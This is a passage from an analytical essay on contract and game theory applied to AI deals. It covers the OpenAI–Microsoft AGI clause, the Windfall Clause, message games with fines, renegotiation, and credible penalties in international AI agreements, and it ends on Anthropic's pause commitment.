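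The timing also counts against the simple reading. The definition was just as vague in 2019, when Microsoft accepted it, and some version of the clause lasted almost seven years. The companies dropped it six months after they had set up a panel to deal with this weakness, and no report suggests that OpenAI ever sent the panel a declaration. Parties also don't usually give up on a contingency because its first trigger was bad. Investors in catastrophe bonds, for example, found better triggers. Buyers of biotech companies often promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date, which works because the regulator would rule on the drug anyway. AI has no such regulator, so OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to rely on a panel that existed only for their deal.

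The clause had come to seem more likely to be triggered, and more money depended on it. Reuters thought it had probably been an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019. By early 2026, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI no longer made deals that would end when it arrived.

Both companies said they wanted certainty, and they could have wanted it even if the panel were infallible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI owes Microsoft 10 a year for five years, and that after each year there is a 20% chance that the panel correctly verifies AGI and ends the payments. On average Microsoft receives 10 + 8 + 6.4 + 5.1 + 4.1, or about 33.6, but it may get as little as 10 or as much as 50. A fixed total of 33.6 is worth the same on average and removes the risk for both sides. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed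 confidential IPO* reports that the company announced a confidential filing in June, about six weeks after the change. Buyers of those shares would have wanted to know whether Microsoft would receive a fifth of OpenAI's revenue for years or only until a panel verified AGI.

Bargaining power also explains some of the changes in the agreement. In 2019 OpenAI needed a billion dollars and computers to train on. In 2025 it needed Microsoft's support for its restructuring, and Microsoft got rights to models built after AGI. By April 2026 OpenAI had Amazon's money and wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud. Directions on Microsoft notes that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not go to court. The April terms look like a trade in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and accepted a cap in return for payments that would continue even if OpenAI reached AGI.

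Unprovability probably mattered indirectly. It gave both companies reason to expect an expensive dispute, which made the clause worth less to each of them and easier to trade away. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions since the start of 2025, so they were used to changing terms that no longer suited them. It is unclear whether they would have kept a clause with a provable trigger, since neither has published its side of the negotiations.

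The Amazon investment may also have had an AGI condition. Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that a large part of Amazon's contribution could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. This would have had the opposite effect to Microsoft's clause, because AGI would have released money to OpenAI instead of ending its payments. The evidence for the condition is second-hand. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon had completed its full $50 billion investment by the end of July. That does not settle whether the condition existed, since the companies may have met it or waived it.

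### A clearer trigger without a good remedy

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, has a trigger that is much easier to verify. An AI company would promise now to share part of its profits for the common good if they ever reached an extraordinary level, such as 1% of the world's output. That would be more than $1 trillion a year, compared with the threshold of $100 billion in total profits that OpenAI and Microsoft chose in 2023. An auditor could check whether the company had earned that much. The difficulty is enforcing the promise if the company breaks it, as English law shows.

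The usual remedy for breach of contract in England is damages, which put the injured party where it would have been if the other had kept its word. Suppose a company sells an almost finished model to a buyer that never signed the pledge, and takes a lump sum before any windfall appears. The charity that was to receive the money must prove what it lost. A court can value a lost chance, but not one it considers speculative. Until a company actually earns 1% of the world's income, a court may consider a claim that one was about to do so too speculative.

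The charity could instead ask the court to order the company to keep its promise, a remedy called specific performance. Judges grant this at their discretion, and usually not where money would be an adequate remedy. They also refuse when the promise was a pure gift, or when the order would force the company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. The pledge could state in advance what the company would owe for a breach, but a court may strike out a sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

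A company that expects all this has little reason to pay. If keeping the promise costs 100, fighting in court costs 5, and the charity wins the full 100 with probability p, then breaking the promise costs 5 + 100p on average. That is less than 100 whenever p is below 95%.

OpenAI would not have faced this problem under the 2019 contract. If its board had declared AGI, OpenAI could have stopped sending Microsoft new models, and Microsoft would have had to go to court. That contract's trigger released the company that held the technology from a duty to share it, whereas the Windfall Clause's trigger would require the company that holds the money to pay, so someone else would have to enforce the payment.

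Lawyers have suggested that the pledge send disputes over damages to experts whom the parties choose in advance, since English courts rarely overturn such experts' decisions. But the company would press for experts who doubt that AI will ever earn so much, and Microsoft would have had a similar motive if it had a say in choosing the AGI panel. Lawyers have also suggested promising shares instead of cash, because courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. Microsoft already has shares in OpenAI, which will be worth more if OpenAI builds something extraordinary, whether or not anyone agrees to call it AGI.

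## Getting the parties to report the truth: message games and fines

The AGI clause first left it to OpenAI's board, and later to a panel of experts, to decide whether AGI had been reached. In a message game, the parties themselves report the answer, and the payments are set so that each does worse by lying. The judge only has to read the reports and enforce the agreed payments, without working out what an AI system can do. Message games are probably the strongest challenge to the view that contracts cannot depend on unverifiable facts.

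Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, generalized the idea. They started from a rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and asked whether a game could make the parties reveal the state and so produce the outcome the rule assigns. They found that if the parties can trade in something like money, a game of at most three stages can do this for almost any rule, in many cases with only two players.

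### A licence priced by what a model can do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer agrees to license its next model to another company for a year. The model may or may not cross an ability threshold, such as being able to run the company's network defences unsupervised. If it does, the licence will be worth 14 to the licensee, in millions of dollars, and if not, 10. The companies want the price to equal whatever the licence turns out to be worth, and they have already shared out the expected gains through a payment at signing. Supplying the licence costs the developer nothing extra. After a month of joint testing both companies know whether the model crossed the threshold, but neither could prove it to a judge. Their contract sets out this game:

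1. The licensee reports "crossed" or "not crossed". If it reports "crossed", it pays 14 for the licence and the game ends.
2. If it reports "not crossed", the developer either lets the report stand, and the licensee pays 10, or challenges it.
3. A challenged licensee pays a fine of 5 to a third party, say a charity, and may then buy the licence for 12. If it refuses, there is no licence, and the developer also pays the charity 5.

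Economists solve such a game from the last move backwards, because each player looks ahead to what the other would do next. The choices form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each is the best available at its point in the game, including points the players never reach.

| | Threshold crossed (licence worth 14) | Threshold not crossed (licence worth 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged licensee buys at 12 | 14 − 12 − 5 = −3 | 10 − 12 − 5 = −7 |
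| Challenged licensee refuses | −5 | −5 |
| **Its better choice** | Buy | Refuse |
| Developer challenges "not crossed" | 12 | −5 |
| Developer lets "not crossed" stand | 10 | 10 |
| **Its better choice** | Challenge | Let it stand |
| Licensee reports "crossed" | 14 − 14 = 0 | 10 − 14 = −4 |
| Licensee reports "not crossed" | −3 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| **Its better choice** | "Crossed" | "Not crossed" |

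If the licensee lies after the model has crossed the threshold, the developer can challenge the report. The licensee must then pay the fine whatever it does next, so it would rather buy a licence worth 14 for 12 than go without. The developer expects this and challenges, because it gets 12 by challenging and 10 by keeping quiet. The licensee ends up with −3, when telling the truth would have left it with 0. If the model has not crossed the threshold, a challenged licensee would refuse to pay 12 for a licence worth 10. The developer would lose the sale and pay a fine, so it does not challenge an honest report. In both states the licensee tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

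The licensee's response to the offer at 12 shows whether the model crossed the threshold, which the judge cannot verify directly. Because 12 lies between 10 and 14, the licensee accepts only if the model crossed it. The licensee's fine must be more than 2, because a licensee who lies and then has to buy at 12 still pays 2 less than the proper price.

A challenged licensee pays the fine even if it told the truth. This seems unfair, but refunding the fine to licensees that refuse the offer would stop the game from working. A liar could then refuse, get its 5 back and finish with 0 instead of −3. The developer would expect that and stop challenging. An honest licensee therefore has to rely on the developer's interest in not challenging it.

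### From one licence to a general theorem

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) builds on games like this one to prove the irrelevance theorem. As in Tirole's example of the laboratory, the parties number the options that they cannot yet describe. The contract lists what each numbered option might be worth to each party. Later, one party announces which options exist, which number each one has, and what each is worth to both parties. The other party can challenge any part of the announcement, with a large fine at stake.

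If the announcement leaves out an option, the challenger points to it. If the announcement misstates an option's value, the challenger can show this by offering a choice. Suppose the licensee has announced that an option is worth 10 to it when the true figure is 14. The developer can make it choose between the option and 11 in cash. The licensee would take the cash if the option were worth only 10, so choosing the option shows that the announcement was false.

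Maskin and Tirole also show that the parties would hardly ever have to play the full game. The parties can add an opening round in which one proposes a single action and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full game. Both know how the full game would end, so the first proposes roughly what the contract intended and the other accepts.

The proof assumes that both parties can forecast their payoffs and start from the same probabilities. The licensee, for example, must assign a probability to the licence being worth 14. Both parties must also learn the state of the world once it occurs, including what each option is worth to the other. A court must be able to check whether a given action is possible, though not what it is worth.

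Someone must also be able to fine a party who lies. The simplest version of the argument allows fines of any size. The general version needs only some ability to transfer money in either direction and a fallback, such as no sale, that the parties can describe in advance and that both like less than what the contract promises them. Finally, the parties must be able to commit not to renegotiate, although both would often gain by cancelling a fine owed to an outsider. Maskin and Tirole argue that even this commitment is unnecessary if the parties are at least slightly risk-averse.

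The theorem does not cover the facts Tirole warned about, which no longer affect what anybody wants. The parties can use such a fact only if they foresee it. Maskin and Tirole imagine a seller whose widgets come out blue if he works hard and red if he shirks, and a buyer who does not care about colour. If the parties foresee the colours, they can agree to pay for blue widgets. If they don't, no game will help later, because the seller gains as much from claiming to have worked hard whether or not he did. Likewise, two AI companies that want to pay for careful testing would have to think of dated test logs when they sign.

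In 2002 Maskin asked why, if these games work so well, no institutions like them have appeared in practice. Later research offers two answers, one about what the parties know and one about how people behave.

### Tiny doubts

In the licence game, both companies are certain whether the model crossed the threshold, and each is certain that the other is certain. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) studies what happens when that certainty is slightly incomplete. Its example, a buyer-seller game from Hart and Moore on which the licence game is modelled, has the same values of 14 and 10 but a fine of 9 and a counter-offer of 6.

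The licence game breaks down in the same way. Suppose that before testing, the model is as likely as not to have crossed the threshold. The developer's test gives the wrong answer once in 100 times. The licensee has run the model on its own network, and its test is wrong only once in 10,000 times. Both companies expect licensees to report honestly. If the developer's test shows "crossed" and the licensee reports "not crossed", one of the tests must be wrong, and the error is about a hundred times more likely to be the developer's. The developer concludes that the chance the model crossed the threshold is only about 1%. It expects the licensee to refuse the offer at 12, so it does not challenge.

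A licensee whose own test showed "crossed" can therefore report "not crossed" and save 4. If the developer comes to distrust such reports and challenges them, the licensee no longer gains by lying and reports honestly, which gives the developer reason to trust the reports again. So there is no equilibrium in which the licensee always tells the truth. More accurate tests don't solve this problem. If both tests became a thousand times more accurate, the developer's would still be a hundred times more likely to be wrong than the licensee's, and the developer's reasoning would not change.

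Aghion and colleagues then proved a broader result that covers any game in which the players move in sequence. If the game brings about a rule that lacks a property called Maskin monotonicity, some pattern of arbitrarily small doubts also gives it a bad equilibrium. A rule is Maskin monotonic if an outcome that is right in one state stays right in any other state where nobody likes it less, compared with the alternatives, than in the first.

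The licence rule is not monotonic. "Licence for 10" is the right outcome when the model has not crossed the threshold. When the model has crossed it, the licensee prefers that outcome to no licence even more strongly, and the developer likes it just as much as before. Monotonicity would therefore require a price of 10 in both states, but the contract is meant to charge 14 when the model has crossed the threshold. Most rules that interest contract theorists are also not monotonic. The result shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but whether real players would end up in it is partly a question for experiments.

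### Fines in the laboratory

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018), 348 students at the University of Melbourne played a game of this kind for money. In each round a buyer and a seller could trade a container worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The price was half the value the buyer announced. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and received a counter-offer at a new price, which was 25 after a low announcement and 75 after a high one. If the buyer accepted, the seller collected the fine as well as the new price. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid 25 and there was no trade.

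In the plain version, each player saw a coloured ball that showed the container's value with certainty. Buyers who knew the container was worth 70 still announced 20 in 30.8% of cases. The later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of these lies, and buyers accepted more than 90% of the resulting counter-offers. Lying became somewhat less common with practice, then levelled off at about a quarter of cases.

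The buyers lied because they feared that a seller would challenge them for telling the truth. In this game a seller could challenge a high announcement too, and an honest buyer would then lose at least 25. In a follow-up with 90 more participants, buyers on average estimated a 30.4% chance of a challenge after an honest high announcement, when the true rate was 9.1%, and a 58.7% chance after a lie, when the true rate was 85%. At the true rates, a buyer would earn about 29.5 on average by telling the truth and 26 by lying. At the rates buyers believed, they would earn about 17 by telling the truth and 37 by lying. Most buyers who told the truth also thought that lying would have paid better, so the fines had little to do with their honesty.

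The researchers then made the signals unreliable by mixing a few balls of the wrong colour into each container. When 5% of the balls were wrong, buyers lied 45.9% of the time after seeing a high signal, and at 10% they lied 52.2% of the time. Even a 1% error rate raised lying to about the level seen at 5%. Another version barred sellers from challenging high announcements, as the licence game does. Lying then fell sharply when the signals were certain but remained common when they were not.

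These parameters made revenge expensive. A buyer caught lying would have had to give up 45 to take 75 from the seller, or 0.60 for each unit of damage. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a game in which revenge was cheaper. Sellers in their experiment could spend money to make a good more valuable, and the price depended on the value the buyer announced. For instance, a buyer whose good was worth 200 might announce 100, and if challenged would pay a fine and get the chance to buy at 105.

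Buyers usually understated the value slightly. When sellers challenged them, they rejected the counter-offer about 80% of the time, even though accepting would have left them better off and refusing meant fines for both sides and no trade. Sellers expected this and mostly let small lies pass. Buyers who had scored high on a questionnaire about returning unkindness two weeks earlier told more of these small lies. The researchers separately tested a stronger incentive for buyers to be truthful and a smaller fine. When the pairs could choose whether to use these games, only 35% and 36% of them did.

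In the licence game, a licensee that is challenged for lying can retaliate at little cost to itself. If it refuses the offer, it ends with −5 instead of −3, and the developer ends with −5 instead of 12. The licensee gives up 2 to cost the developer 17, or about 0.12 per unit of damage. That is less than the 0.17 to 0.46 that people would pay, according to estimates from the experiments on retaliation. The game can fail even if the licensee isn't spiteful. The developer gains 2 by challenging a lie successfully and loses 15 if the licensee refuses, so it won't challenge if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 2 in 17, or about 12%. The licensee gains by lying if it thinks the chance of a challenge is below 4 in 7.

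Some redesigns help with one problem and worsen another. Suppose the companies cut the offer from 12 to 11 and drop the developer's fine, which the game doesn't need because a developer that wrongly challenges already loses a sale worth 10. Refusing the offer out of spite now costs the licensee 3 and the developer 11, so the licensee gives up 0.27 for each unit the developer loses. But the developer gains only 1 by catching a liar, so it won't challenge if it expects the licensee to refuse more than one time in 11.

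It is hard to say how far students' behaviour carries over to companies. A board that answers to shareholders may find it difficult to throw away $2 million out of spite. But a dispute between two companies can be much more bitter than one between strangers in a laboratory, and the developer only has to think the risk is as high as 12%.

### Better games

Fehr and his co-authors later dealt with much of this problem in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021). They revised the theory to include people's wish to retaliate when treated unkindly, and it then accounted for how their participants had behaved. They used the revised theory to design a new game that was less vulnerable to retaliation, and it achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the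 large fines in the usual designs than against message games in general.

Shorter games can also work despite some kinds of doubt. In the licence example, the companies could drop the reports and fines. The developer names a price of either 13 or 9, and the licensee takes the licence at that price or goes without. The licensee will pay 13 only if the model crossed the threshold, so the developer asks for 13 if it did and 9 if it did not.

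The game can still work when the parties doubt their tests. Suppose the licensee's test shows "not crossed", the developer asks for 13, and the licensee infers that the developer's test shows "crossed". If the licensee trusts both tests equally, it values the licence at 12 on average and refuses, so the developer gains nothing by bluffing. The game fails if the licensee trusts the developer's test much more than its own, because the developer could then ask for 13 every time. The high price must also exceed the licence's value in the low state. With prices of 9 and 8, the developer would always ask for 9.

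Another line of work does not rely on exact values. When two women claimed the same baby, King Solomon proposed to cut the child in half and gave it to the woman who begged him not to. This would fail if the false claimant begged too. Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, study disputes, such as those over internet domain names, in which the claimants know who the rightful owner is and outsiders do not. Their game has two stages of claims and relies on a threat to take the property away from all the claimants, and on the rightful owner's preferences about who else should have it.

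The designer needs to know only how each claimant ranks the outcomes, not how strongly they prefer one to another. That would be an advantage with AI, where the parties may agree that a stronger model is worth more without being able to say whether it is worth 14 or 40. But the game settles ownership, and nobody disputes who owns the model in the licence example. EconPapers' *Details about Richard Holden* lists another article on the same dilemma, *An ordinal solution to King Solomon's dilemma*, from 2025.

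### What countries would need

Two companies could play the licence game using existing institutions. A bank could hold the money for the fines from the day of signing, and a court could enforce the result, although an English court might strike out very large fines. Two countries have no court to collect a fine, so they would have to deposit the money beforehand with a holder they both trust.

Suppose country A has a new model and an agreement with country B that covers capability surprises. A year's use of the model is worth 10 to A if the model is ordinary and 40 if it has a surprising ability, but after a surprise the agreement requires A to restrict the model and share defences against it, which leaves A with 25. Each country has deposited 20 with a third country's central bank. A reports "ordinary" or "surprise", and B may challenge a report of "ordinary". If B challenges, A loses its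 deposit, and the central bank offers A 12 to shelve the model for a year. If A accepts, B loses its deposit too. If A keeps the model running, B receives A's deposit.

If the model is ordinary, A would rather have the 12 than a year's use worth 10. A false challenge would therefore cost B its deposit, so B has no reason to make one. If the model is surprising and A lies about it, B would challenge, A would choose to keep the model running, and B would win 20. A would end up with 40 − 20 = 20 by lying and 25 by telling the truth, so it reports the surprise. The central bank has to record what the countries reported and which option A chose, which requires no expertise in AI.

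The deposits must be large relative to the stakes. A gains 15 by lying if nobody challenges, so its deposit must be more than 15. If the model turned out to be worth 100 to A unrestricted and 25 with the restrictions, the deposit would have to be more than 75. The countries must set the deposit when they sign, so it may be too small if the model proves more capable than they forecast. B's deposit must also be large enough to deter false challenges. If having A's model out of use for a year is worth more than 20 to B, B can challenge an honest report just to bring that about.

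Holding the deposits would be difficult, because any country that can build the most advanced AI can put pressure on most central banks. *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts* argues that games of this kind require more commitment than courts can now provide, and that smart contracts might supply it. These are programs on a shared, unalterable ledger that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. A smart contract could hold the deposits and pay them out without anybody's permission. But it couldn't make sure that A had shelved the model after taking the 12, so the countries would still need inspectors.

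An honest government would also lose its deposit if its rival challenged it, and would have to explain the loss at home. The Melbourne buyers feared that kind of loss, and many lied to avoid it. Spite is less of a danger in this game than in the licence game. If A lied and B caught it, A could do B 40 worth of damage only by shelving a model worth 40 in exchange for 12, which would leave A 28 worse off.

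The hardest requirement is that B must know what A's model can do, and A must know that B knows. A gains by lying if it thinks the chance of a challenge is below three quarters. Companies that have tested a model together for a month can probably meet this requirement, but a country that relies on rumours and a few intelligence reports about its rival can't. A country in B's position would need people inside A's laboratories or a share in the testing. With that access, it may also be able to collect evidence that would convince outsiders, and then the countries would not need the game. The game would still be useful if the evidence was too dangerous to show to outsiders, for instance if inspectors had watched the model design a weapon.

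## When the parties would rather rewrite the deal

Message games work by threatening the parties with a wasteful outcome if they disagree. In the licence game, a disagreement between the developer and the licensee would leave a useful model unlicensed and send money to a charity. Each side tells the truth to avoid that. But if they did disagree, the two companies would have good reason to cancel the contract, along with whatever they still owed the charity, and license the model after all. If both expect this from the start, the threat no longer gives them a reason to tell the truth.

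Economists call an arrangement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never all prefer to replace it when the time comes to apply it. The term describes the outcomes that a court would enforce in work on contracts, and the punishments that the parties threaten each other with in work on repeated dealings without a court.

### Splitting the fine

Suppose the model has crossed the threshold, so the licence is worth 14. The licensee has lied about this, the developer has challenged the lie, and the licensee has paid a fine of 5 to the charity. If the licensee now refuses to buy at 12, the contract gives it no licence, and the developer must also pay the charity 5.

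At that point the two companies can sign a new contract, in which the developer sells the licence and pays no fine. Together they gain 19, of which 14 comes from the licence and 5 from avoiding the fine. If they split this gain evenly, each ends with 4.5 instead of −5. The licensee has lied and been caught, but it still does better than the 0 it would have got by telling the truth.

The developer can work this out too. It gets 4.5 by challenging the lie and 10 by keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet. The licensee therefore reports "not crossed" and pays 10 whatever the model can do. A larger fine on the licensee wouldn't help, because the developer would still rather let the lie pass.

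Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved a general version for the sale of a single item, showing that if the parties replace every wasteful outcome, the contract can only produce one price for all cases. In their example, a seller must spend 1.2 to make an item that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 to the buyer. Charging 0.9 in the first case and 1.7 in the second would bring in 1.3 on average, which covers the cost. But both kinds of buyer will accept a single price only if it is 1 or less, so the seller doesn't make the item, although it would be worth 1.5 on average.

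The fine goes to an outsider because a fine paid to the other party would reward that party. But the outsider can make side deals too. Hart and Moore consider a scheme in which the buyer reports what the good is worth and the seller reports what it costs. The buyer pays the outsider the seller's figure, and the outsider pays the seller the buyer's figure. Neither can change what it pays or receives by lying, so both tell the truth, and the outsider collects a fee at signing to cover its losses. But just after signing, the buyer and the outsider can privately agree to refund each other's payments and act as one company against the seller. The original contract could forbid this, but they could route the deal through subsidiaries and middlemen that the contract doesn't list.

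### What a long-term contract is still worth

Hart and Moore asked what a contract can achieve, assuming that nothing can stop the parties from rewriting it. In the earlier example, the buyer owed 8 for a licence, and two worthwhile trades fell through. Both trades go ahead if the parties can bargain by letter before delivery and either can deny having received a letter. When the licence is worth 12 and costs 10 to supply, the price rises to 10, just enough to make the seller willing. When it is worth 7 and costs 5, the price falls to 7.

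No worthwhile trade is lost, but the new prices discourage investment. In the first of these cases, suppose the seller could have invested beforehand to cut its cost from 10 to 9. The price would then have risen only to 9, and the seller would have made no profit on the trade either way.

A contract protects investment better if the parties can say in advance exactly what they will trade. Suppose a customer wants a developer to build an AI tool, but nobody yet knows which of n possible tools will be useful. The customer can spend 3 now on reorganising its work, which will make the useful tool worth 5 more to it. Without a contract, the two will bargain later and split the gain, so the customer would get back only 2.5 and won't reorganise. If the contract names the right tool at a fixed price, the customer keeps all 5. But a guess is right only one time in n, and after a wrong guess the two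 still bargain and split the gain. On average the customer gets back 2.5 + 2.5/n, which is more than 3 only if there are fewer than five possible tools.

The parties could instead let one side name the tool once both know which one is useful. A developer with that right could name a cheap, useless tool and charge for switching. A customer with that right could demand the most expensive tool and ask for money to give it up. Ilya Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) proves, for a model of this kind, that no cleverer procedure solves the problem. As the number of possible trades grows, the value of the best long-term contract falls toward that of having no contract. This matters for AI because parties contracting over a system that does not yet exist may face a very long list of possible trades.

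### Making the threat stick

Maskin and Tirole accept that fines paid to outsiders invite side deals, so they propose a punishment in which all the money stays between the two parties. If a challenge fails, the challenger pays the other party a random amount, which can be negative. Suppose the developer's challenge fails and a coin is tossed. On heads the developer pays the licensee 60, and on tails the licensee pays the developer 50. The licensee gains 5 on average, but if it would pay 5 to avoid a risk of this size, the toss is worth nothing to it. The developer loses 5 on average and dislikes the risk just as much, so it is 10 worse off.

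The developer therefore has a reason not to challenge falsely, and the licensee has no reason to make an honest challenge fail. The two would like to call off the toss and share the 10 saved, but even then the developer would be 5 worse off. Maskin and Tirole show that, with devices like this, efficient contracts exist even in Segal's model, provided that the parties are slightly risk-averse and the fines can be as large as necessary.

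A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars barely minds a risk of $60 million, so the stakes of the coin toss would have to be enormous, and it is hard to imagine a board agreeing to them.

Maskin and Tirole also ask why rational parties can't promise not to renegotiate, as people do when they set up an irrevocable trust. The parties could register their contract publicly and play the message game in front of an arbitrator. They could also agree that any second contract is void and that whoever produces evidence of one collects a large penalty from the other, so each party to a secret side deal would gain by revealing it.

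Hart and Moore had already considered penalising anyone who proposes to scrap the contract, and had found a way round the penalty. The proposer could bring the other party a new contract in person, with a clause waiving the penalty, and keep hold of it until the other party signed. Maskin and Tirole's version of the penalty blocks this, because the waiver would also be void. They credit Oliver Hart with another way round, which is to undo the first contract through deals with middlemen.

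Two companies under one legal system might make such a commitment hold, but countries would find it harder. In the earlier game with deposits, a country caught lying could shelve its model, and a central bank would then hold most of both countries' money. If the two governments jointly asked for the money back, the bank would have to refuse them for the commitment to hold, even though they are its only depositors and the only parties to the agreement.

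Other replies rely on timing. Much of the theory of renegotiation models the court as carrying out the trade. Watson (2001), in *Contract, Mechanism Design, and Technological Detail*, points out that one of the parties usually carries it out, at a particular moment after which it is too late to bargain. In the paper's example, a masonry supplier hires an agency to prepare advertising for a trade show. If the agency makes an effort, the campaign will be worth 5 to the supplier and 3 to the agency, which will gain new clients from it. Otherwise the campaign is worthless.

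The supplier agrees to pay just under 5 if it uses the campaign at the show and nothing if it doesn't. It will use a good campaign and leave out a bad one, and once the show opens there is nothing left to renegotiate. The agency therefore gains almost 8 by making the effort. If the court chose whether to use the campaign, no contract could give the agency more than 4 for its effort. The contract works less well if the supplier's effort is what makes the campaign good, because the supplier could then keep at most 5 of the 8.

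An AI company could copy this by charging only if the customer runs a model during a particular event, such as an election. The method works best when the weaker model would be worthless. In the licence game, a customer charged 13 for use would run a model worth 14 but not one worth 10, so the companies would cut the price before the deadline to avoid leaving the weaker model unused.

Rubinstein and Wolinsky found that delay can also protect a contract. If drawing up new terms takes at least a day, a contract can punish a lie by making the parties wait, because they cannot recover the lost time by renegotiating. In their model, the price can then once again rise with the item's value to the buyer and to the seller. For two AI companies, this looks like the most practical of these replies because it requires only a timetable. A few weeks' delay can be a serious penalty when models become outdated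 so quickly.

### Punishments that the injured side wants to carry out

The two-country game relied on a threat never to limit again after a defection. Carrying it out would leave each country with 2 a year, when they could forgive the defection and each go back to 4. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that such a threat is implausible if the players can talk. If both still believe that cooperation can work, they have no reason to give it up forever because one of them once cheated.

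They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads, even after a breach, to a future that both players like less than another future the same equilibrium allows. "Never limit again" fails, because after a breach both countries would prefer the future they had before it. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same definition.

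In 1983 Farrell conjectured that no cooperation in a repeated game like this one would pass such a test. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) showed that cooperation can pass if the injured player profits from the punishment. In the two-country game, the violator could limit alone for one year, after which both countries would limit again.

| | Year of the breach | Next year | Each later year |
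|---|---|---|---|
| **Never limit again:** violator | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| **Never limit again:** other country | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **One-year penalty:** violator | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **One-year penalty:** other country | 0 | 5 | 4 |

During the penalty year the injured country gets 5. It would get 4 by forgiving, so it has no reason to forgive.

The violator must be willing to accept the penalty. If it limits alone, it gets 0 this year and 4 next year. If it refuses, it gets 2 this year and 0 next year, when the penalty starts again. Accepting is at least as good when 4δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.5. The penalty must also deter the breach. A violator gets 5 and then 0, instead of 4 and then 4, so each country complies when 4 + 4δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.25. Both conditions hold when δ is at least 0.5. The old threat required a δ of only one third, so the countries have to be somewhat more patient, but they no longer depend on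 a threat that neither would want to carry out.

A one-year penalty is not enough in a surprise year, when defecting yields 9. The violator would get 9 and then 0, while staying honest is worth 4 + 4δ, which is always less than 8. A two-year penalty works if 4 + 4δ + 4δ² ≥ 9, which requires a δ of about 0.72 or more. The threat never to limit again required a δ of 0.71, so insisting on a credible punishment raises the threshold only slightly here.

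Farrell and Maskin's test is harder to pass in other games. They study two firms that secretly agree to keep prices high and punish cheating with a price war. The agreement passes only if each firm gets at least about 32% of the profits. A firm with more than about 68% could not earn that much during a price war, so it would rather forgive the other firm's cheating than punish it.

With more than two countries, the injured ones may prefer to forgive a cheat. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a case in which each country that cooperates loses 4 and every country, including itself, gains 3. Two cooperating countries get 2 each. If one cheats and then makes amends by cooperating alone, the other gets 3, so the injured country prefers to carry out the penalty. Three cooperating countries get 5 each, but while a cheat makes amends the other two get only 3 each, so they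 would rather forgive it and resume full cooperation.

In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, but the largest number that can do so depends on the costs and benefits. As many as 150 can if each country's cooperation costs it 149 and brings every country a benefit of 1, but each then ends up only 1 better off. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's countries can cooperate fully only when the total gains are small. Researchers later built a laboratory game to match these assumptions and found very limited support for two of the theory's predictions, including that the number of cooperating countries does not depend on the size of the group. Even so, the forgiveness problem is a reason to start small. An agreement on the most advanced AI might at first need only the United States and China.

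### What the one-year penalty assumes about AI

The penalty deters cheating only if the injured country is likely enough to notice the breach. With δ = 0.9, a violator gains 1 in the year it cheats and loses 3.6 in the penalty year, so cheating leaves it worse off on average if the chance of detection is at least 28%. In a surprise year the violator gains 5 and loses 6.84 over a two-year penalty, so the chance of detection has to be at least 73%. Inspectors therefore have to be most reliable when the stakes are highest, which is also when a country planning to cheat is most likely to do so.

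A penalty that rewards the injured country has a drawback too. That country earns 5 in a penalty year and 4 in an ordinary one, so if the two governments judge each other's conduct, each has a reason to treat an ambiguous electricity bill as evidence of a secret training run. The accused country may then refuse a penalty it thinks it doesn't deserve. The easier it is to make a punishment credible in this way, the more the countries need an outsider to decide whether a breach took place.

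A technical lead may also last longer than the penalty. Suppose a year of unrestricted development leaves the violator better off by x in every later year. With δ = 0.9, those later gains are worth 9x, so a one-year penalty deters the breach only if 1 + 9x ≤ 3.6, or x ≤ about 0.29. With δ = 0.5, x can be as high as 1. Patience usually helps cooperation, but here it makes cheating more attractive, because a patient country cares more about a lasting lead. But patient countries can also sustain longer penalties. With δ = 0.9, a three-year penalty would deter the breach for x up to about 0.97.

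These sums don't account for the injured country developing AI freely during the penalty while the violator holds back. A year of that might cancel a year's head start, unless the violator's new models could speed up its research without any large training run, in which case the limits might do little to slow it down. The violator may also decide that limiting its AI while its rival races ahead is too dangerous, and refuse the penalty.

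### A promise with nobody on the other side

Two parties can rewrite an agreement only if both consent, but a company can release itself from a promise it made on its own. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

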